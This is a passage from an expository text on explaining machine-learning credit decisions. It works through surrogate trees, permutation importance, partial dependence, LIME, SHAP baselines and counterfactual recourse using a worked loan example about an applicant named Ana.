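| 10 | 33 | 3 | 2 | 32 | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The missed-payment rule agrees with the model on eight applicants out of ten, so its fidelity is 80%. It is wrong about applicants 4 and 7. The mistake is unlikely to bother applicant 4, who got the loan, but it could harm applicant 7, whom the model refuses even though she has never missed a payment. If the lender sends her this summary, she will naturally conclude that her file contains someone else's missed payment, and she may spend weeks trying to correct a nonexistent error. The model actually refuses her because of her income. With 28,000 euros instead of 25,000, she would have scored exactly 70.

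The income rule does better, with nine out of ten. A program that looked for the best single question would choose it, and Ana would read that the lender approves people who earn at least 44,000 euros. If she then found a job that pays 44,000 and applied again, she would score 61 and the lender would refuse her again, because with her missed payment and one year at the address she would need to earn 53,000.

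Larger trees help less than one might expect. Here are two that match the model on all ten applicants:

- Approve anyone who earns at least 44,000. Approve anyone else only if they have no missed payments and earn at least 28,000.
- For people with no missed payments, approve from 28,000. For everyone else, approve from 51,000.

Two new applicants each earn 48,000 and have one missed payment, but one has lived at her address for a year and the other for five years. The model scores them 65 and 83, so it refuses the first applicant and approves the second. The first tree approves both applicants, and the second tree refuses both. Neither tree includes time at address, and the original ten applicants could not have revealed this omission because both trees have perfect fidelity on them. Trepan's artificial cases would soon reveal it in a model this small. But when a model has hundreds of features,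 many readable trees may imitate it about equally well and still describe it quite differently.

### Shuffling and averaging

It is also possible to study the model without building a second one. Permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, measures how much a model relies on a feature by scrambling that feature:

1. Measure the model's error on a set of applicants.
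2. Shuffle one column of the table, such as missed payments, so that each applicant receives somebody's value at random and keeps all their other details.
3. Run the model again and measure the new error.
4. Repeat with other shuffles, and take the average.

Importance of a feature = average error after shuffling it − error before.

"Error" usually means wrong predictions about repayment. Nobody knows yet whether these ten people would repay, so we can instead count how often shuffling changes the model's decision, which makes the error before shuffling zero. With applicant 2's clean payment record, Ana scores 80 and the decision changes, but with applicant 2's income she scores 62 and it doesn't. Averaged over every possible shuffle, the decision changes for 30% of applicants when we shuffle missed payments, 19% for income and 15% for years at the address.

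So missed payments matter most, even though the best one-question surrogate was about income. Both results are correct. The four highest earners in the table have all lived at their addresses for at least three years, so a question about income also picks up some of the effect of a settled address. Shuffling breaks that connection, which helps show what the model itself responds to. But it can also create impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year credit history, and the model's treatment of them may be a poor guide to how it treats real applicants. When two features carry nearly the same information, training may also spread the weight across both, so each looks less important than the information they share.

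An importance figure doesn't say whether a feature helps or hurts. For that one can use partial dependence, which another statistician, Jerome Friedman, proposed in 2001. Choose a feature and a value, give that value to every applicant, leave everything else alone, and average the scores. Then do the same for other values. For the value v,

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, the other features of applicant i),

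where f is the model's score and the sum runs over all n applicants. With no missed payments, the ten applicants would score 87.9 on average. With one each they would score 68.9, with two 53.9 and with three 38.9.

On this curve, a first missed payment lowers the average score by 19 points, but no applicant's score falls by that amount. It falls by 15 points for the six applicants who have been at their address for two years or more, and by 25 for the other four, including Ana. A plot with a separate line for each applicant would show the two groups. The average is still useful for spotting that something odd happens at the two-year mark. If everyone had two years at their address instead of one, the average score would rise by 7 points, whereas each further year adds only 2.

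### Babic and Cohen's objection

In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) argue that a surrogate explains the wrong thing, because it is "a second, separate function" that the lender didn't use to make its decisions. If the surrogate matched the model everywhere, the lender could use it instead and wouldn't need the black box. The two must therefore give different results in some cases, so people who plan around the surrogate may be relying on a rule that the lender doesn't apply.

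They illustrate this with an imaginary law school that admits students on their college grades and their score in the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. A neural network makes the decisions, and a straight line approximates it. The line is close to the network for average applicants, but a student with an excellent test score of 175 would infer from it that a grade average of about 3.0 was enough, when the network requires at least 3.4. This is the same kind of mistake as Ana's 44,000 euros.

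They also call such explanations "insincere-by-design". Suppose a prisoner asks a judge's clerk why he didn't get parole. The clerk looks through the morning's decisions, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that he was denied because he lacks one. The clerk has found a pattern, but he doesn't know whether the judge cared about diplomas. If the successful prisoners had all worn blue T-shirts, an explanation based on T-shirts would have fitted the decisions equally well.

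Babic and Cohen mainly criticize methods that fit a separate surrogate around each individual, which can give two applicants incompatible accounts of the same model. An overall surrogate avoids this fault because everyone gets the same rule, but that rule is wrong for people like applicant 7. The "second function" objection does not apply to permutation importance and partial dependence, which run the actual model, although their results are averages that may not be true of anyone.

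Babic and Cohen also respond to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who argues that people need a legitimate justification from a bank, even if it isn't the reason that produced the decision. They give the example of two pilots flying one behind the other. If the leader slows down because of thick cloud but says it was because the gap between them had grown, the follower will be unprepared the next time they meet cloud, even though the stated reason was respectable. They add that courts tolerate some rationalisation from human judges because people can't reliably know their own motives. A lender doesn't have that excuse if it could have used a model whose reasons anyone can read. Babic and Cohen think readable models should be the default unless there is evidence for using something else, but they don't want to ban black boxes, which are sometimes more accurate.

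One reply is that all useful models simplify, much as Besold and Uckelman said of everyday explanations. This seems right but incomplete. A regulator who wants to know how a lender treats 10,000 applicants can learn a lot from a decision tree that is wrong about 500 of them, provided she knows roughly which 500.

The reply is much weaker when the lender sends the summary to one person. The credit model's result decides Ana's application even if it is wrong about whether she would repay. The surrogate doesn't decide anything, so if it is wrong about applicant 7, it is just a false statement about what happened to her. The lender could check that the surrogate and the model agree on each applicant before sending the letter. This would catch the errors for applicants 4 and 7, but it wouldn't help Ana, because the income rule correctly predicts her refusal while misleading her about how to avoid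 another one.

### What an overall account is good for

Of the five tests, an explanation of a model's overall logic has the most trouble being specific to the person, because everyone gets the same text. Ana could work out her own case from the exact formula only because her formula is very short. Whether the explanation is true to the actual decision depends on the method. The exact formula passes this test, but a surrogate can fail it even when it gives the right result. Explanations that are truer to the decision tend to be harder to understand, since almost anyone can follow a small tree but almost nobody can follow a network's weights.

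An overall account is most useful for challenging a policy. Once the lender publishes the heavier penalty for recent movers, a consumer group can ask what evidence supports it and whether it mainly affects young people and renters. A single applicant could not easily learn this from her own refusal.

An auditor who can run the model can also test for a forbidden factor, for example by changing only the applicants' gender and seeing whether any scores change. In *Loomis*, the defendant said that COMPAS treated gender as a risk factor, and the state said that the program only compared each offender with others of the same sex. Somebody with access to the program could have changed an offender's gender and looked at the score before that comparison. If the state was right, the score would have stayed the same.

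Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment showed that a surrogate is poor evidence that a model ignores a forbidden factor. Even testing the model directly can miss discrimination if a permitted feature, such as a postcode, acts as a proxy for the forbidden one.

All of this requires access to the model, and often to the data. Without that access, an outsider reading a lender's summary is much like the Houston teachers, who had a description of the method but could not rerun it.

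## Local explanations that give each feature a share of the result

Ana might be satisfied with knowing what counted against her and by how much, without an explanation of the whole model. A feature attribution gives her this as one number for each feature. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. Both require only that the lender can run the model, so they work as easily on a neural network as on a points table.

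### A straight line around one person

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which is short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". They reasoned that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. For a credit applicant, the method goes roughly like this:

1. Make up many variants of her application by changing some of her details at random.
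2. Run the model on each variant and record the score.
3. Give each variant a weight, which is smaller the less the variant resembles her real application.
4. Fit a straight-line formula with only a few features to these scores. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The fitting step looks for the formula g that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²,

where f(z) is the model's score for variant z, g(z) is the formula's score for it, and π(z) is its weight. Ribeiro and colleagues used π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the variant and the real case, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.

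These explanations can show developers that a program is untrustworthy despite its high accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism and was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that one of its predictions rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

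A straight line fits Ana's case less well. If her income and missed payment stay the same and only her years at the address change, the model gives her 53 points at zero years, 55 at one, 67 at two, and two more for each year after that. A line through the first two scores rises two points per year, so it predicts 57 at two years. The model gives 67 because the extra deduction for recent movers no longer applies.

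A wider neighbourhood doesn't solve the problem. If we fit the line to zero, one and two years with equal weights, the slope is seven points per year, and the line puts Ana at about 72 after three years. She would expect to get the loan, but the model would give her 69. If we fit the line to the whole range from zero to six years, the slope is about 3.8. The slope changes with the width of the neighbourhood, even though Ana and the model stay the same.

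Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model bends sharply even close to the case, there may be no line that represents it faithfully. They suggested measuring how well the line fits the variants and showing the user the result. This would reveal that the wider lines fit poorly, but the line through zero and one year fits its tiny neighbourhood perfectly and still misses the jump just outside it.

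### Sharing out a difference

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which explains a difference between two scores instead of a slope. SHAP uses a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among members whose contributions depend on one another. It treats the features as the team and the score as the winnings.

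The calculation compares Ana with a baseline, in this case applicant 2 from the earlier table, who earns 45,000 euros, has no missed payments, has lived at the same address for six years and scored 97. Starting from that record, we replace its details with Ana's one at a time and note how much the score changes at each step. The change from each detail can depend on the order of the replacements, so we repeat the process for every order and average the changes for each detail.

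| Order of replacement | Income | Missed payment | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, payment, address | −7 | −15 | −20 |
| income, address, payment | −7 | −25 | −10 |
| payment, income, address | −7 | −15 | −20 |
| payment, address, income | −7 | −15 | −20 |
| address, income, payment | −7 | −25 | −10 |
| address, payment, income | −7 | −25 | −10 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−7** | **−20** | **−15** |

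In the first row, the score falls from 97 to 90, then 75, then 55. The missed payment lowers the score by 15 points if the record shows six years at the address, and by 25 if it shows one year. The extra ten-point deduction applies only when the record has both a missed payment and a recent move, and averaging over the orders splits it equally between them. The shares add up to −42, the change from 97 to 55.

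Written as a formula, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't contain i. The term v(S) is the score when the features in S have Ana's values and the others have their baseline values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For the missed payment, the formula gives 2/6 × (−15) + 1/6 × (−15) + 1/6 × (−25) + 2/6 × (−25) = −20.

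Lundberg and Lee argued for this division from three properties. The baseline's score plus the shares must equal the person's score ("local accuracy"). A feature that is absent gets no share ("missingness"). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its share must not fall ("consistency"). They proved that, for a given definition of an absent feature, only Shapley's division has all three properties. LIME with its usual weights can violate local accuracy or consistency. Lundberg and Lee also found weights that make LIME's fitting step produce Shapley values, and using them became a common way to compute those values.

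### The same refusal against another baseline

Applicant 3 earns 30,000 euros, has no missed payments, has only just moved in and scored exactly 70. Compared with applicant 3, Ana gains 8 points from her higher income and 2 from her one year at the address. The missed payment lowers her score by 25 points in every order, because both applicants moved recently. These shares add up to −15, which again equals the gap between the two scores.

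The shares for Ana's income and address have both changed sign, although the person, the model and the method are the same. Neither answer is wrong. Ana earns less than applicant 2 and more than applicant 3.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Missed payment | Years at address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 2 | 97 | −7 | −20 | −15 | −42 |
| Applicant 3 | 70 | +8 | −25 | +2 | −15 |
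| Average over the five approved applicants | 94.6 | −10 | −17 | −12.6 | −39.6 |
| Average over all ten applicants | 73.9 | −3.3 | −6.5 | −9.1 | −18.9 |
| Zero for every feature | 40 | +38 | −25 | +2 | +15 |

Zero, the reference in the last row, is a common default in some kinds of attribution, and for a picture an all-black image is at least a plausible blank. For a loan, zero means someone with no income who moved in this year, and Ana looks good compared with that person. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference, so choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the explanation.

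Programs often compare a person with the whole population, as in the row for all ten applicants. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), the shares then explain why the person got this score rather than the average, even though there may be no possible case with the average score. In Ana's case, this baseline also makes her address the main factor and her missed payment a lesser one, because the ten include two people with worse payment records. Compared with applicant 10, who missed three payments, Ana's single missed payment has a share of +30, which cancels much of its negative share against everyone else.

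In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) found the same cancellation in a model of hourly bicycle rentals. The hour of the day had a tiny share on average but the largest share in over 60% of the individual comparisons.

The explanation can still depend on which people are in the baseline, even if all of them only just passed. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records and explained each refusal twice, once by comparing the applicant with a random sample of people who had narrowly passed, and once with the narrow passers most similar to the applicant. The leading factor differed for 32% of the refused applicants. By comparison, replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula behind the simulation, while keeping the same reference people, changed the leading factor for only about 7%.

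In the most extreme case, a person was using 53% of their available credit and had one seriously overdue account. The randomly chosen people who passed also used 53% on average, so credit use got a share of −0.07, slightly in the person's favour, since positive numbers mean more risk here. The similar people who passed also had late payments, but they used only 27% of their credit. Compared with them, the person's credit use got a share of +1.14 and became the main reason for the refusal.

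### Features that go together

In the calculations above, leaving out one of Ana's features means filling it in from somebody else's record. Lundberg and Lee's definition instead gives the missing feature the values typical of people who share the details already known, which is called the conditional version. Several of their practical methods assume that the features are independent and fill the gaps from the whole population, which is the marginal version. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two versions agree only if all the features are independent, and a person's financial details rarely are.

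Merrick and Taly show why this choice matters using an invented removals company whose model hires every man and no women. In their data, 90% of applicants are men, and every applicant who is good at lifting is a man. The model gives a man who lifts well a score of 1, and the average is 0.9, so the features share the difference of 0.1. The conditional version gives sex and lifting 0.05 each, because knowing that he lifts well reveals that he is a man. The marginal version gives sex the full 0.1 and lifting nothing, because the model never uses lifting ability. The conditional version would therefore badly mislead a woman who suspected discrimination.

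A problem with the marginal version, as with permutation importance, is that it runs the model on combinations of details that no real person has. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of widely used software default to the marginal version, and that it can inflate the apparent importance of correlated features. A partial remedy is to change linked details together. Sudjianto and Burakov replace a person's credit limit, balance and percentage used as a single block, since any two of them determine the third. The conditional version used to be very slow to compute. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) usually got the best available results with a model already trained on tables in general, which doesn't need retraining for each combination of features.

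A researcher studying which facts carry information about a prediction has good reason to use the conditional version. But if a refused applicant asks what the lender's model did with her data, the marginal version seems clearly better, as long as the lender avoids absurd combinations of feature values.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Almost always, 22 of them ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a loan refusal where one method showed that a bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal and another showed that it had counted against the refusal.

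Krishna and colleagues then measured how closely six methods agreed when applied to models trained on four datasets. The methods were LIME, a version of SHAP and four that use the rate at which the output changes with each input. Two of the datasets were tables, one of 4,937 defendants scored by COMPAS and one of 1,000 German loan applicants. The third contained news articles and the fourth photographs. For each pair of methods, they counted how many of the top features matched and checked whether those features had the same rank and sign.

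For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on the German loan data, perhaps because there were 20 features to rank instead of seven. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. One exception was that LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches of a photograph mattered.

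They also showed practitioners and researchers pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. The local slope for Ana's income is +1 per thousand euros, because more income would raise her score. Her Shapley share for income against applicant 2 is −7, because she earns less than applicant 2. Under Krishna and colleagues' measure, these two numbers disagree because their signs are opposite, but both are correct. Sarpong and Commey conclude that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, since each depends on choices about references, neighbourhoods and what it means to leave a feature out. That answer is reasonable for a researcher, but much less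 helpful to someone who receives only one of the explanations and isn't told which choices it depends on.

### Running the same method twice

Running the same method twice on the same decision can also produce different attributions. An exact Shapley calculation needs every combination of features, eight for Ana's model and over a million for a model with 20 features. Programs therefore usually sample the combinations, the baseline people or both. LIME generates its variants at random. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this randomness, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

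In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on the same model and person, drawing a new sample of 100 baseline people each time. In one example from the German loan data, two runs explaining the same confident refusal shared none of their top three features. One listed loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, and the other listed savings, current account status and credit history.

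How often this happens depends heavily on the data. With one type of neural network on the German loans, the leading feature stayed in first place in about 96% of runs. With the same type of network on a larger credit dataset called Give Me Some Credit, two runs gave different leading features 42.9% of the time. Choosing the 100 people more carefully reduced this to 32%. Condensing the baseline into a few typical profiles made the runs much more consistent, but their top three features often differed from the top three that the full training data gave.

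These results are slightly at odds with *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026), an expert assessment that gave SHAP four out of five for stability and LIME one. The scores are relative judgements based on the literature, and Sovrano and colleagues mainly used "stability" to mean that similar people get similar explanations. A method can score well on this measure and still vary between runs.

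Part of the instability comes from keeping samples small to save computing time. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 cases once, or roughly ten seconds each. A lender that has to explain one refusal could use a far larger sample. It could also fix the sample in advance so that every run gives the same answer, but the applicant still wouldn't know whether another sample of 100 customers would have produced a different main reason. Hwang and colleagues recommend running the method several times and reporting how much the results vary.

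### Choosing the baseline on purpose

Merrick and Taly think the trouble comes from treating the baseline as a technical setting. People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. If grading software gives a student's essay a B+, she probably wants to know why it didn't get an A−, so the right comparison is with essays that got an A− rather than with all the essays. Whoever produces the explanation should therefore decide on the question first, then choose reference cases that fit it and report which ones they used. Once the question and references are fixed, each feature's Shapley share has one correct value, and one can estimate and report the sampling error.

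They tried this on loans from Lending Club, an American lender. Their model gave a well-paid borrower a 0.28 risk of default, which was too high under a threshold that accepted 15% of applications. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, credit score, income and the ratio of debt to income each had a share of 0.00, so these features looked irrelevant. When they compared the borrower with accepted applicants, the shares were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts was the main factor in both comparisons. Most applicants in the first comparison had also been refused, so that comparison was a poor guide to what separated this borrower from the people who got loans.

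Approved applicants are the natural baseline for explaining a refusal. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) applies single-baseline Shapley shares to the notices that American lenders must send. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues for using approved applicants as the reference because such a notice should show people where they fell short. Ana's letter could read: "Compared with the average for our approved applicants, you scored 39.6 points lower. Your missed payment accounts for 17 of those points, your time at your address for 12.6 and your income for 10."

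This is a good defence of the arithmetic. The letter's claim is definite enough that an expert with the right records could show it to be false. But a lender can disclose its baseline and still have chosen it badly. "Approved applicants" could mean all of them, the ones who barely passed or the ones most like Ana, and Sudjianto and Burakov's 32% comes from a choice between the last two. They treat this as a policy decision that the Shapley formula cannot make. A lender could pick applicant 2 to blame Ana's income, or applicant 3 to blame only her payment record. The lender has to commit to a baseline before anyone complains, just as it does with the explanation method. Sarpong and Commey's survey ends with a ten-item checklist of choices that researchers should report with an attribution, and a refusal letter needs to include at least the choice of baseline.

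### What Ana can do with her shares

Attributions are short and clearly specific to the person. Shapley values are also fairly faithful to the lender's decision, since each share is an average of differences between the actual model's outputs, although most of the records used combine data from two people. LIME is less faithful because its coefficients belong to a separate formula, so Babic and Cohen's objection to surrogates applies to it in full.

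A feature's share is easy to misinterpret. The model changes the score by 15 or 25 points for a first missed payment, never by 20, even when the explanation says "Your missed payment accounts for 20 points". Similarly, the model never subtracts points for a short stay alone, although a reader would naturally infer that from "time at address: −15". Both numbers describe a comparison, so readers can't interpret them without knowing what the applicant is being compared with.

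The shares also apply only to Ana's own result. The missed payment lowered it by 17 points against the approved applicants, but that doesn't tell her how much a missed payment would lower anyone else's. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove that SHAP values give no information about a model's other predictions if the model can be an arbitrarily complex decision tree.

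The shares are not advice either, although people will be tempted to read them that way. Suppose Ana's missed payment is a clerical error and the lender used all ten applicants as its baseline. Ana sees that the missed payment has a share of −6.5, so she adds 6.5 to her 55 and gets 61.5. She concludes that correcting the record isn't worth the trouble, because she would still be well short of 70. In fact, the correction would take her to 80 and get her the loan. With applicant 2 as the baseline, the same method would give her 75, which is above the threshold but still wrong. Of the five baselines in the table, only applicant 3 and the all-zero record give her the correct figure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* likewise objects that ranking reasons by their shares may not help people find errors or worthwhile changes, but it leaves open whether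 the law requires a ranking that does.

An outsider can check Shapley shares by recomputing them, which the Houston teachers could not do with their scores. But the outsider needs the model as it was on the day of the decision, the method's settings and the baseline records. To verify the letter about approved applicants, Ana's expert would need those applicants' incomes, payment histories and addresses, and the lender would have good reasons not to share other people's files.

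## Local explanations that say what would have changed the result

Feature shares misled Ana about what would happen if the lender corrected her record. The lender could have run the model again with no missed payments on her record and told her, "You would have got the loan if your record had shown no missed payment." This is a counterfactual explanation, and the lender can produce it without a baseline or anyone else's file.

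*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) argued that people should receive a counterfactual explanation for every automated decision about them, good or bad, to help them understand the decision, contest it, or get a different result next time. It also argued that a lender can do this without explaining the model's internal logic. Even the small neural network in one of the paper's examples had 941 weights, which few people could do anything with, whereas anyone can follow a sentence about missed payments. The EU's highest court has since suggested explanations of this form.

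Their definition adapts an idea from the philosophy of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that knowing something requires that you would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues propose that a fact explains a belief if the belief would change without that fact. In this sense, the missed payment explains the lender's prediction about Ana, even if the prediction is wrong.

### Finding the nearest change

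Ana would also have got the loan with an income of a million euros, but it wouldn't help her to know this. A useful counterfactual changes as little as possible. Training a model keeps the cases fixed and adjusts the weights. The search for a counterfactual keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the case, looking for the altered record x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is Ana's real record, f(x′) is the score of the altered one, y′ is the score she needs, and d is the distance between the two records. The first part penalises a record that misses the target, and the second penalises one that strays far from Ana's own. The program raises λ step by step until the altered record comes close enough to the target. (For a loan, any score of 70 or more would count as reaching it.)

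The distance has to add up euros, missed payments and years, so it needs a common scale. As a first choice, Wachter and colleagues suggested

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between a person's value for feature k and the median value. For the ten applicants in the earlier table, it is 8.5 for income (in thousands of euros), 0.5 for missed payments and 1.5 for years at the address. A lender could also leave the units alone, or divide by the standard deviation, a more common measure of spread.

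| Change to Ana's record | New score | Distance, unscaled | Distance, MAD | Distance, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 80 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.02 |
| Income of 53 instead of 38 | 70 | 15 | 1.76 | 1.40 |
| Four years at the address instead of one | 71 | 3 | 2.00 | 1.03 |
| Income of 41 and two years at the address | 70 | 4 | 1.02 | 0.63 |

Without scaling, the nearest change is to remove the missed payment. On the other two scales, it is for Ana to earn 3,000 euros more and stay a year longer, which takes her past the two-year mark where the extra deduction ends. If the lender wants to mention only one feature, the nearest change is to income on the MAD scale and to the missed payment on the standard deviation scale, where the address is a close second.

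All four statements are true, but Ana would respond to them differently. If she hears about the missed payment, she will check her record and may find a clerical error. If she hears about her income, she will look for a better job, and if she hears about her address, she will stay where she is for three more years (two would leave her at 69). *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary reasons, which are concise but may not exist, from sufficient ones, which always exist but can be numerous. Each change in the table is sufficient on its own for Ana, so none is necessary.

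Wachter and colleagues encountered the scaling problem with a network that predicted law students' first-year marks from race, college grades and an entrance test. They looked for the smallest change that would give each student an average prediction. With unscaled distances, one student with a college grade average of 2.7 would have needed 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at about 4. With the MAD scale, the same student could keep the 2.7 but needed a test score of 34.9 instead of 18.3.

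For both black students in the example, the nearest counterfactual included being white, which is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

### From a nearby record to something Ana can do

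If Ana accepts the refusal but wants a better result next time, she may seek recourse, which Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe as an attempt to change a future decision. If she thinks the refusal was wrong, she may contest it, which they describe as an attempt to change a past decision. They report two philosophical arguments for offering recourse. The first is that people cannot plan their lives without knowing how to avoid another refusal. The second is that recourse gives people real options, but only if they can make the changes and have a varied enough choice of them.

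A program that looks for recourse normally keeps some features fixed, such as age, because Ana can't become younger. A lender might also fix missed payments, since she can't change last year's payments, but the search would then leave out the one entry she could get corrected tomorrow. Wachter and colleagues let every feature vary independently, partly so that counterfactuals could guide people in checking their data for errors. A lender that wants to support both recourse and contestation probably has to run the search twice, with different features fixed.

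Some people have no recourse. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) proves this with a scoring rule much like this one: an applicant needs five points, gets one for each of five things she can do, and loses two for a trait she cannot change. An applicant with that trait can get at most three points. The paper also proves that everyone has recourse if a linear model uses at least one feature that people can raise or lower without limit. Ana's model isn't quite linear, but income plays this role in it. The increase required may still be unrealistic. Applicant 10, who earns 33,000 euros and has three missed payments, would need to earn 71,000.

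Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, therefore suggest telling people about features they could realistically use to change the result. A feature's responsiveness score is the probability that the person can reach the desired result by changing that feature alone. Suppose Ana can get a raise of at most 10,000 euros. No raise up to that amount would be enough by itself, so her income has a responsiveness score of zero, although it accounted for 10 of the points she lacked against the average approved applicant. Citing such a feature as a reason for rejection gives consumers what Cheon and colleagues call "reasons without recourse", and they found that standard practice in consumer lending can do this.

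### Four hidden assumptions

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that explanations of what would have changed a result help people only under conditions that lenders rarely check.

One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to an action. In their example, a lender looks at income and length of employment, and tells an applicant to earn more. If he takes a better-paid job, his length of employment drops to zero and he may fail again. If he waits for a raise, both features improve, so he needs a smaller increase in income than the lender said. Similarly, if Ana moves to another city for a job that pays 53,000 euros, she will score 68 and the lender will refuse her again.

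The best reply is to search for actions an applicant could take instead of altered records. Causal recourse looks for the easiest action that, with all its side effects included, probably leads to approval, so it would count the move to another city as part of taking the job. This needs a causal model of applicants' lives, which lenders don't have. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, although knowing which features affect which others is enough to find actions that will probably work.

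Another assumption is that the spread of the data shows how hard a change is. Barocas and colleagues point out that a year in a job might count the same as 5,000 dollars of income under one lender's data and 10,000 under a competitor's. Neither figure measures the applicant's effort. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) supports the criticism with a pilot study in which people read about refused loan applications and chose between two possible changes for each. They picked the one that was nearer on a weighted distance measure only 36.29% of the time, less often than if they had chosen at random. The lender could instead ask applicants what they are able to change. The study suggests that even rough answers would help, because people often chose an option only to avoid an implausibly large change in the other one, and would accept changes below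 some limit.

Lenders also tend to assume that the loan is all that matters to applicants. An applicant who wants a new job for its health insurance won't stay in the old one to improve his credit score. Applicants can mostly weigh such things for themselves if the lender offers several options, but they also need to know what not to change. Ana might not realise that moving would hurt her chances of getting the loan, because a letter about income needn't mention her address. Wachter and colleagues' definition includes the condition that everything else stays the same, so the lender could print that condition and list the features it covers.

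The last assumption is that the model is stable, responds to each feature in a consistent direction, and produces only a yes or a no. If a model favours people with two to four years in a job but not those with five, an applicant can overshoot by staying too long. The lender can prevent this by requiring the model to respond in one direction only, as Ana's does. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes another option, which is to compute a whole region of acceptable changes instead of a single target. Lenders also set interest rates, and the change that gets someone an expensive loan may not get her a cheap one. The lender can state the terms, but Barocas and colleagues worry that it would choose the rate that makes it the most money.

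These replies leave the lender with a lot of discretion. Better advice also requires the lender to know more about Ana's health, family and plans, which she may reasonably want to keep private. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox. At a minimum, they want lenders to disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like a lawyer's duty to a client.

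### When the model changes before Ana returns

It might take Ana three years to follow the lender's advice, and lenders often retrain their models. A nearest counterfactual is especially vulnerable to retraining because it only just reaches the threshold. With an income of 53,000 euros, Ana would score exactly 70. If the new model took off 16 points for a missed payment instead of 15, she would score 69.

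Advising her to earn 58,000 would be safer, but that income would be harder for her to reach. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) proved that there is such a trade-off between the difficulty of a change and the risk that it will no longer work under a new model. In *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) developed a method that allows for a range of possible changes in the model, and proved a limit on how much harder this makes the recommended change.

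The data needn't change for this problem to arise. Usually many models fit the same data about equally well but treat some individuals differently, which is called predictive multiplicity. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, look for the nearest change that satisfies all of these models at once. For linear models, the altered record x has to satisfy

score(x) − √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x) ≥ threshold.

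Here a model counts as a plausible replacement if its fit is at most ε worse than that of the best model. The matrix H measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights change. The square root is therefore a safety margin, which is large when the prediction for x depends heavily on weights that the data leave uncertain. The guarantee covers an approximation of the set of plausible replacements, and for neural networks it covers only changes to the last layer.

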